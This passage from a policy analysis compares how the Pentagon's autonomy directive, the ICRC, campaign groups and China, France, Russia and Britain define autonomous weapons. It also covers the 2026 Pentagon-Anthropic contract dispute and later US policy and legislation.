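| Waiver in urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

The operator must still be a person rather than a computer program, even though "human" was removed before "operator", because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The 2012 glossary also defined the operator as a person, so the word "human" was redundant. Without it, however, the requirement for a person to select the target depends on one line of the glossary, which a later revision could change.

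A less noticeable change, to the definition of target selection, may matter more. The 2012 directive defined selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which is plainly a decision. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, yet it also lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify targets. The 2023 text avoids a contradiction by requiring that the operator keep control over "the decision to select", but the older wording more clearly separated identification from selection.

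The new definition of "specific target group" made the directive stricter. Under the 2012 text, someone could have argued that "enemy tanks of this model" was a specific group and that a weapon searching for them was semi-autonomous. The revision also added requirements for testing weapons that use AI and dropped a 2012 rule about what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles may do after losing contact with their operators.

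### Three weapons under the definitions

Suppose a frigate's crew selects an enemy ship on radar and fires a homing missile, which switches on its seeker near the ship's expected position and guides itself in. The missile is semi-autonomous because the crew selected an individual target and the directive allows the missile to do the homing. The directive expressly classes missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the selected target.

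If the missile hits a fishing boat that drifts into view, this would be an "unintended engagement" under the directive. The missile would still be semi-autonomous, because the definition refers to the targets it is "intended" to engage. But if the crew fires the same missile down a strait hoping it will find a warship, nobody has selected a target, and the missile is working as an autonomous weapon.

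The frigate also has a close-in defence gun. On its automatic setting, the gun detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and fires within seconds. The crew switched the gun on but did not select that missile, so the gun is autonomous. It is also operator-supervised, because the crew can stop it. If the crew sets the gun to wait for approval, the operator selects each target and the gun works semi-autonomously. The Pentagon would still review it as an autonomous weapon, because it has both modes.

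The third weapon is a munition that circles over an area for an hour and dives on any radar transmitter that matches its target profile. The operator chooses the area, the time and the kind of target. A kind of target is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. If the operator could call off the attack by radio, the munition would be operator-supervised but still autonomous. If it sent back video and waited for the operator to select one radar, it would be semi-autonomous.

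Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has worked much like the third weapon, finding and attacking radar emitters by itself. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The 2023 wording supports a stronger claim than "arguably", unless an operator has already located the particular radar the drone is to attack.

### What a supervised weapon gains

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. This is in addition to the ordinary process for buying and testing weapons. Four groups of weapons can skip it:

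- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against attacks that come too quickly or in too large a number.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

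Supervision alone is therefore not enough for an exemption. The weapon must also be defensive and must select materiel (equipment, not people). The frigate's gun meets these conditions, but the searching munition does not, even with a radio link, because it looks for targets to attack.

The limit to materiel requires senior review of autonomous weapons that target people, but officials could still approve them. The limit also seems to concern what the weapon selects, regardless of who may die. An attacking aircraft is materiel even if it has a pilot, so a supervised air defence system could apparently shoot it down without having gone through senior review.

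The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before development. They check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment and that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more operator input. The officials also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, whether testing plans are adequate, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

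Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research among the officials who review the system. Their evidence must now come from tests rather than plans. Among other things, the officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour, and that the full legal review is complete.

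The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of all these weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

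The public knows little about how the review process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described the Pentagon's silence nine months after the revision. Congress has since required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the report goes to its defence committees. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon.

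### Human judgment, with or without a loop

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called the word "a flexible term" and argued that no fixed level of judgment would suit every weapon and every kind of warfare.

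The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains judgment as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than control over each shot. A commander could satisfy the requirement by studying an area, concluding that only enemy radars are operating there and launching the searching munition, even if nobody looks at the radar it eventually hits.

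Officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the directive sets out. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, quotes an unnamed Defense Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in either version of the directive. Horowitz pointed out in 2025 that the requirement for human judgment does not mean that a weapon has a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service also states this.

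The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon. That is true, but a person also decides to lay a pressure mine, so it does not distinguish one weapon from another. If the official meant that a person approves each target, the statement contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Sources also disagree about whether the directive prohibits anything. According to Just Security, a "natural reading" is that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service writes that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The second reading fits the text better because the directive sets up a procedure for approving such weapons, which would make little sense if it also banned them.

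### How well the test holds up

The main advantage of the Pentagon's test is that it does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. It counts the early Harpy as an autonomous weapon because the Harpy found its own targets, though without modern AI. An ordinary anti-ship missile stays outside that class as long as the crew chooses the ship, even if engineers give the missile a better image recogniser. A definition based on AI would miss the Harpy and might include the upgraded missile. An official quoted by Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, likewise noted that not all autonomous weapon systems will use AI.

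Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that the current version of the directive was meant to adapt to new technologies. He had the job of updating it at the Pentagon, so he is not neutral, but the way its definitions handle weapons from different decades supports his claim.

The test also prevents a manufacturer from reclassifying an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous just by adding a stop button.

Critics can reply that the operator's selection may be a formality. The directive lets software find and identify targets and recommend them to an operator, who may then do little more than agree. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people may have been working on them at once. If a person selected each target, every munition in those attacks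 could be classed as semi-autonomous, however little time the person had. The directive does not cover planning software that is not part of a weapon system.

NOTUS also describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran. The military had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. The mistake does not seem to reveal a flaw in the directive's definitions, since bad data would mislead an operator with any weapon. The definitions classify weapons, while rules on training, interfaces and the law of war govern the quality of decisions. The label "semi-autonomous" is therefore weak evidence that a person thought carefully about a target.

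The word "intended" creates a second difficulty. Two identical drones can belong to different classes because their owners plan to use them differently, as the case of the Altius suggests. The directive partly deals with this by requiring senior review for weapons with both modes, unless an exemption applies, and by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. These rules make sense for an organisation that can inspect its own weapons and discipline its own officers, but they would be much less useful to a foreign government trying to work out what a drone will do.

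Just Security argues that the Pentagon should state how tightly bounded a target group must be, and doubts that "any armored vehicle" would be specific enough. The 2023 glossary already excludes general classes, so that example would not qualify. The criticism is stronger for groups that move or split up. It is stronger still for AI agents that plan an attack in several steps, because the directive assumes that selection happens at an identifiable point and can be attributed to either an operator or a weapon.

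Excluding mines is awkward for a test that is supposed to cover old weapons. Mines have their own rules, including Amended Protocol II, and excluding them limits the policy's scope without implying that they lack autonomy. But it also lets the Pentagon avoid deciding whether a pressure plate "selects" the person who steps on it.

### The dispute with Anthropic, and OpenAI's contract

The definitions became commercially important in early 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic later asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials became concerned that the company might try to restrict its use. The military had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

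The Pentagon then reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to change some of its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and would put troops and civilians at risk.

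The Pentagon said it needed no such restriction. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He called "all lawful purposes" a "common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising military operations.

If both sides meant the same thing by "autonomous weapons", they disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could forbid it. But the directive does not define Anthropic's term, "fully autonomous". Under the directive, an automatic gun that defends a ship is an autonomous weapon, and the United States has long used such defences. Parnell's statement is therefore false under his own department's definition. He presumably meant weapons that no operator supervises, or perhaps only offensive ones. Anthropic's restriction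 is ambiguous in the same way, and a contract would have to specify whether it covered supervised defences.

"All lawful purposes" also permits more than Parnell's statement suggests. No US law or policy bans autonomous weapons outright, so the phrase would cover them once they had passed the required reviews. A spokesman's assurance that the Pentagon has no interest in a use does not bind later officials. However, a supplier's veto could interfere with operations that elected officials and commanders consider lawful and necessary. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude, or any other leading AI model, in an autonomous weapon.

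On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction in one of them on 26 March. On 8 April the other court, a federal appeals court, denied Anthropic's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service interprets that denial as undoing the injunction.

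Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's decision a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute showed that the Pentagon wanted to set its own safeguards rather than accept a supplier's, but it doesn't by itself support the paper's broader conclusion, because the directive's reviews remained in force.

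The directive matters even more to a company that accepts the Pentagon's formula. If OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons only as far as law and Pentagon policy do, most of the restriction comes from the directive. A clause requiring human control "where policy requires it" would not require anyone to approve each target, because the directive does not. The Pentagon could also loosen the restriction by revising the directive, without renegotiating the contract, unless the contract refers to the version in force on a particular date.

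### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered such a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not propose new definitions of autonomous weapons. The update is supposed to make the adoption of AI "deliberate", keep AI systems within the chain of command, and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers.

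The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to supervision than to approval. If the Pentagon adopted it as the standard for weapons, a human on the loop would satisfy it.

Other parts of the memorandum are relevant to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible.

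A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. Gallego (2026) was more concerned about changes that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment than about definitions. He warned that accidents could kill American troops or civilians in host countries, and that allies might respond by restricting US bases and overflights. An adversary might therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon fielded too quickly. He requested answers by 26 June to six questions, including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

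The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. An unpublished revision may exist, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but does not require him to tell the public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by October 2027.

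Members of Congress have proposed putting some limits into law. MeriTalk describes three bills from Democratic senators:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, as well as the use of AI to authorise nuclear launches or for mass surveillance.
- Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a designated commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons.
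- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict AI in domestic surveillance, nuclear deployment and fully autonomous weapons.

Slotkin's wording is closest to an approval rule, and so is stricter than the directive. How much stricter would depend on whether "authorisation" meant approving a target or approving a launch, since an operator who sends the searching munition to an area has explicitly authorised the launch. Schiff's "final authority" leaves a different gap, because a commander with a veto could claim to have that authority.

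The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would do less to settle the definition. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, which the bill does not explain. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

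The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" defences against small drones. The 2023 directive already exempts weapons of this kind from senior review if they defend a base or vehicle, select only materiel as targets and have an operator who can stop them.

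## The Red Cross and campaign view: a weapon fired by its sensors is autonomous

The ICRC classifies a weapon by what sets off the strike. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a general target profile. In a 2022 position paper, the ICRC wrote that such a weapon "self-initiates or triggers a strike".

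The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon uses almost the same words as the ICRC's, but the ICRC applies "select" more widely. It counts a match between a sensor reading and a target profile as selection, so on its reading a pressure plate selects whoever steps on it. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons senior officials must review, while the ICRC uses its own to decide which weapons a new treaty should ban or restrict.

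### What the user does not know

According to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. For example, a soldier who sets the roadside munition to fire on its sensor alone knows only that something heavy may set it off. That could be an army lorry that night or a school bus the next morning, or the munition might never fire. A soldier who fires a rifle at a truck, by contrast, knows what the bullet is meant to hit, and where and when.

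How much the user knows in advance about a strike depends on the weapon. Someone who lays a mine knows where it will explode, but not when or whom it will hit. If the weapon is a munition that circles over a valley searching for radars, the user doesn't know in advance where it will strike, when, or what it will hit.

The law of war requires people to make judgements about each attack. They must direct it at a military target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call it off if it turns out to be unlawful. A rifleman firing at a truck can make these judgements about that one target. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must make these judgements at that point for every strike that might follow, wherever and whenever the weapon is active.

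The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when such an attack begins. Its own reading has some support in Amended Protocol II, which applies several of the rules for attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

### Target profiles and what falls inside them

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, distinguishes in *Target profiles* (2020) between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a person decides that force should land at a certain place and time because the target is there. With a sensor-triggered weapon, a person specifies a kind of thing, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors detect a match.

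The profile only approximates the kind of thing the user has in mind. A typical anti-personnel mine might explode under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, which includes soldiers but also children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms. Fewer things press that hard, so its profile is narrower, but it still does not match vehicles exactly. Article 36 cites 2001 research by Loughborough University that found a skipping child can easily exert a downward force of more than 150 kilograms.

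The danger of a poor target profile depends on what else is nearby. Suppose a munition homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, and its search area contains six military vehicles and four civilian ones, each equally likely to attract it. A single strike has a 40% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the weapon strikes three different vehicles, the chance that at least one is civilian is 1 − (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8), or about 83%. In a desert with only the six military vehicles, a weapon using the same profile would hit no civilian vehicles. A commander therefore needs to know what else in the area matches the profile, as well as what the weapon is meant to hit.

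More sophisticated software could narrow the profile, but it can also make the profile harder to understand. Article 36 points out that a machine-learning system may respond to features no person would notice, so testers cannot easily predict which harmless objects it will mistake for targets.

Some governments' representatives have suggested giving weapons a second profile of things they must not hit, so that, for example, a munition would deactivate itself if it detected an ambulance. Article 36 is wary of this because, under the law, people and objects are presumed civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, and a list of recognisable exceptions would put the burden on civilians to look like civilians. Commanders might also use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to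 cross its line of fire, because the setting is more controlled and there are few ways for a protected object to appear in it. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how crews would behave, and Article 36 offers no data on that.

### A mine and a homing missile

The ICRC describes mines that their victims set off as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", because they detect a person or object and explode without anyone intervening. Mines that a soldier detonates by command don't meet this definition. Spider was therefore an autonomous weapon with the battlefield override on, but not in its standard setting. The roadside munition would be autonomous under the sensor-alone and veto rules, but not if an operator had to approve each shot.

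The class also includes close-in guns that defend ships, active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a tank, sensor-fused munitions that detect armoured vehicles by their heat, and some loitering munitions. The ICRC says that these weapons, which need not use AI, either fit the definition or have modes that do.

Homing missiles are harder to classify. The ICRC excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets. If a frigate's crew picks out an enemy ship and the missile locks on before launch, the missile is clearly not an autonomous weapon by this definition. Article 36 puts such missiles in a separate category. Nobody sets the exact time and place of impact, but a person has chosen the specific object, or at least the radar signal, that the missile will follow.

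It is less clear whether the ICRC would count a missile that switches on its seeker only near the ship's expected position. The Pentagon classes such a missile as semi-autonomous because of the crew's intentions and tactics. The crew has chosen a ship, but the seeker has to find it again by looking for something that fits a stored profile. The ICRC's phrase "pre-defined targets" could mean the ship the crew chose or the profile. The first reading seems closer to the ICRC's reasoning, provided that the crew has good grounds to expect only one ship in the seeker's view. If the crew fires the missile down a busy strait to find whatever warship is there, it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, as it would be under the Pentagon's.

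### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

The ICRC proposes a treaty that would prohibit only some of the weapons it classes as autonomous. The first of its two prohibitions covers unpredictable weapons, whose effects a user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. The ICRC says that weapons incorporating machine learning are likely examples, along with some swarms. Its argument is strongest for software that goes on learning after activation, because the weapon then changes after the commander has approved it. The argument is weaker for software that engineers have frozen and tested, which may be hard to explain but does not change in use.

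The second prohibition covers weapons designed or used to target people. A tank remains a military target from one hour to the next, but a person's legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one preparing to raise a weapon. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Article 36 also objects on moral grounds that such weapons reduce people to data points and kill them for matching a pattern, which would be true even if the sensors never made a mistake. Neither organisation argues that autonomous weapons must never kill anyone, since a weapon that attacks tanks will kill their crews.

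The ICRC would allow the remaining weapons within limits. Applied to a munition that searches for radars, they might work as follows.

| Limit | Effect on the munition |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | It may attack military radars, but not a hotel where troops are staying |
| Duration and area | It may search one valley for an hour, but not a province for a week |
| Scale | It may make only a set number of strikes |
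| Situation | Its users may not launch it where civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Supervision | As far as feasible, an operator can watch it, intervene in time and deactivate it |

If supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. Most of these limits resemble current practice. The ICRC says that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception.

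Users of autonomous weapons thus have a duty to supervise them, but a supervised weapon is still autonomous. An operator with a veto may learn what the target is before the strike, unlike someone who lays a mine, but the weapon still fires if the operator does nothing. The ICRC also argues that the law may already require a commander to choose a weapon that allows intervention over one that acts too fast for it, if the alternative is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. If so, an army could not excuse the lack of a veto simply by pointing to the speed of the weapon it had chosen.

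However, the duty's qualifier, "as far as feasible", leaves a good deal to the judgement of the armed forces, and the ICRC does not say how many seconds an operator needs for an intervention to be timely.

### From a ban on killer robots to a wider class

Before campaigners adopted this structure, *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. It called for a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons", a term that covered out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons supervised so little that they were effectively out of the loop.

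In that scheme, whether a weapon was in the banned class depended on how well people could supervise it. A defensive gun would be banned if its crew had only half a second to judge each target, but not if they had enough time. A government couldn't escape the ban by installing a stop button that nobody can use. But compliance would be difficult to verify, because an inspector would have to know how the crew worked under attack as well as how the gun was built.

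In a 2023 review of the Pentagon's revised directive, Human Rights Watch proposed that states prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and adopt rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. The third proposal makes sense only if some autonomous weapons can be under such control, so the term now covered a wider class of weapons, and the proposed ban applied to only part of it.

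Its current position is much the same. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked states in Geneva to drop the word "lethal" from their working definition, and worried that adding the word "identify" could narrow the class of weapons covered (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026). In September, it urged states to adopt the draft text as it stood or in a stronger form (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The text required human judgment and control, including the ability to deactivate the weapon, but did not ban targeting people. Human Rights Watch still wanted that ban but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

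Article 36 likewise seeks a treaty that would prohibit "fundamentally unacceptable" autonomous weapons and ensure meaningful human control over the rest (*Autonomous Weapons*). Its later paper, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes 2026), calls on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for recommending targets until there are international rules. The sensor-based definition does not cover software that proposes a target for a person to approve, because no sensor triggers the strike, and the ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons expressly leaves such tools aside. Even a very broad definition of autonomous weapons can therefore miss cases in which the human decision is nominal.

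Regulating a wider class of weapons under lighter rules seems to have broader support than a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, while the Congressional Research Service lists about 30 that want a ban, though the two counts measure different commitments. This support has not yet produced a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a CCW conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

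### Is the class too wide?

The best argument for the wide class is that all sensor-triggered weapons share the same danger. Commanders don't know what these weapons will hit, whether they rely on a spring or a neural network. Mines are very simple and have done enormous harm to civilians, so a definition that required sophisticated software would exclude the best-documented example of the problem. A wide class also spares lawyers from deciding when an "automatic" weapon becomes "autonomous". Article 36 accepts that some of these weapons are more predictable than others, but treats this as a reason for different rules within the class.

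Critics can object that a class containing a land mine, a ship's gun and a hunting drone is too varied to be useful. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades without much public outcry, and Article 36 concedes that people have not considered some anti-missile systems "excessively problematic", despite certain incidents. It also recognises that states may resist a broad definition because they fear a treaty would restrict weapons they already own.

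The usual reply is that a weapon can be regulated without being banned. Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating autonomy* (2021) proposes regulating all systems that apply force by processing sensor inputs, but prohibiting only some of them. Two treaties offer precedents. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ban on anti-personnel mines left anti-vehicle mines legal. In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch also accepted that the Pentagon's exemption for local defence against incoming materiel "may be legitimate".

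This reply works well for a ship's gun in open water, which fires at missiles under a crew's watch, usually with no civilians in its path. It is less convincing for other weapons in service. An anti-vehicle mine on an ordinary road cannot tell a tank from a tractor and may stay live for years unsupervised, so it would break most of the ICRC's limits. An automatic gun defending a base in the middle of a city would also be hard to reconcile with those limits, because they would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, with no stated exception for defence. Governments that own such weapons are therefore right to think that the proposed rules would restrict them. But the restrictions come from the limits on use, which negotiators could relax for particular weapons without changing the definition.

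## The narrow view: a weapon that people can still stop or direct is not autonomous

China, France, Russia and Britain have each proposed or used a definition that reserves the strongest label for machines beyond human control. Most of these definitions exclude mines, ships' automatic guns and radar-hunting drones. The four states disagree about what puts a machine beyond control. China's definition depends largely on whether anyone can stop the machine, and France's on whether the machine can change its own mission. Russia requires that no operator be involved, and Britain used to require that the machine understand what its commanders want.

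### China's five features

In April 2018 China submitted a position paper to the CCW talks in Geneva that listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. Lawfare, which quotes the list, calls it very narrow:

- Lethality.
- Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
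- Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Because of the third feature, any weapon with a working abort function falls outside the class. The roadside munition under the veto rule is therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, but not by China's.

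China also said at that meeting that it wanted a new protocol against fully autonomous weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked about development and production, the delegation confirmed that the ban would cover only use. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The two announcements were compatible because the proposed ban would not have covered development or a swarm that its operators could recall.

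China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the five features to describe "unacceptable" systems. States could ban weapons with all five, on the model of the CCW protocol against blinding lasers. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous, but they would have to comply with the law of war and remain under human control, and people would have to be able to suspend them "at any time". Each country would decide how to regulate them.

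Some weapons fit neither category. A radar-hunting drone without a radio link attacks only radars and does not learn in flight, so it lacks two of the five features required for the unacceptable category. It does not fit the acceptable category either, because nobody can suspend it after launch.

China does not seem to have changed its definition since. In its *Working paper* of November 2025, China supports the Geneva talks but does not define the weapons again. Gerald Mako, in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), finds that China still required all five features throughout the 2025 sessions and that it supports a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature". According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China welcomed the Geneva group's consensus report in September 2026,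 which contains its own characterisation of the weapons.

### France: machines that change their own mission

France (2021) divided lethal autonomous weapons into "fully" and "partially" autonomous systems. A fully autonomous system acts without human supervision or a chain of command. It sets its own objectives, or changes its program or its mission without anyone's approval. With a partially autonomous system, a commander assesses the situation and then delegates tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within set limits.

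A partially autonomous weapon can therefore select its own targets. If a commander sends a munition to search one valley for radars for an hour, France would call the munition partially autonomous, while the Pentagon would call it autonomous. France would call it fully autonomous if it could decide by itself to search the next valley too.

France has renounced fully autonomous weapons. The Defence Ethics Committee endorsed this decision in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), written at the request of the armed forces minister. The committee observed that the official French definitions describe systems that "do not yet exist". It noted that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. But it thought such weapons were possible in the medium term, and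 that terrorists or hostile states might acquire them.

The committee did not count a naval mine that detects a warship as even partially autonomous, because the mine only links one sensor to one reaction. The ICRC, however, calls a weapon autonomous because it has such a link.

The committee also decided that a weapon's class should not depend only on how well people use it. A partially autonomous weapon must have technical safeguards, or an inherent design, that prevent misuse and keep commanders from giving up their duty to assess the situation. The committee recommends emergency deactivation as one possible safeguard, but only "if necessary". The French distinction thus depends less on whether someone can stop the weapon than on whether someone has set its mission.

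### Russia: each state chooses its own form of control

Russia (2018) objected to defining lethal autonomous weapons by their ability to identify a target and give the command to strike, because that would include highly automated weapons already in service. It argued that those weapons often perform such tasks better than people do and are selective enough to comply with the law of war. In its view, no lethal autonomous weapons were yet in operation.

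In 2024 Russia proposed its own definition, "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The phrase "other than ordnance" excludes mines and probably also drones that explode on their targets.

The same document recommends that an operator or an "upper-level control system" be able to intervene in a lethal autonomous weapon and deactivate it. Russia's definition does not specify whether an operator who stands ready to do this is "involved". If so, a weapon built as Russia recommends would not meet the definition. If not, a stop function does not affect a weapon's class, and Russia agrees with the United States on this point.

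Russia holds that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that control need not be direct. Its list of control methods includes limits on targets, duration and area, which restrict what a weapon can hit. It also includes reliability, operator training, and supervision of production and disposal, which are sensible precautions for almost any weapon but do not give anyone control over a particular attack. An army could use several of these precautions and still field a weapon that follows the sensor-alone rule.

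In 2025 Russia rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no basis in law. Its June paper, Russia (2026), calls discussion of restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI. Russia is thus making any new rules conditional on an agreed definition while opposing the definitions that would cover weapons in service. In September its delegate told CCW members that its position on regulation "remains unchanged".

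### Britain's definition and the House of Lords

Britain's Ministry of Defence formerly defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under this definition, autonomy depends on the machine's intelligence, not on human control. A drone that hunts for radars according to a fixed program does not understand its commander's intent, so it would not be autonomous even if nobody could recall it.

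Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objected that such a machine might be impossible to build, as the ministry had acknowledged. Britain could therefore sound progressive by saying it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons, without restricting anything it might want to buy.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and asked for a new one within eight months. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor quoted by Army Technology, said that most states at the UN took an autonomous weapon to mean one that operates without further human intervention after launch, or one that selects and engages targets autonomously. The committee feared that unclear language could lead to "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry" (quoted in Article 36's *Lords AI committee*).

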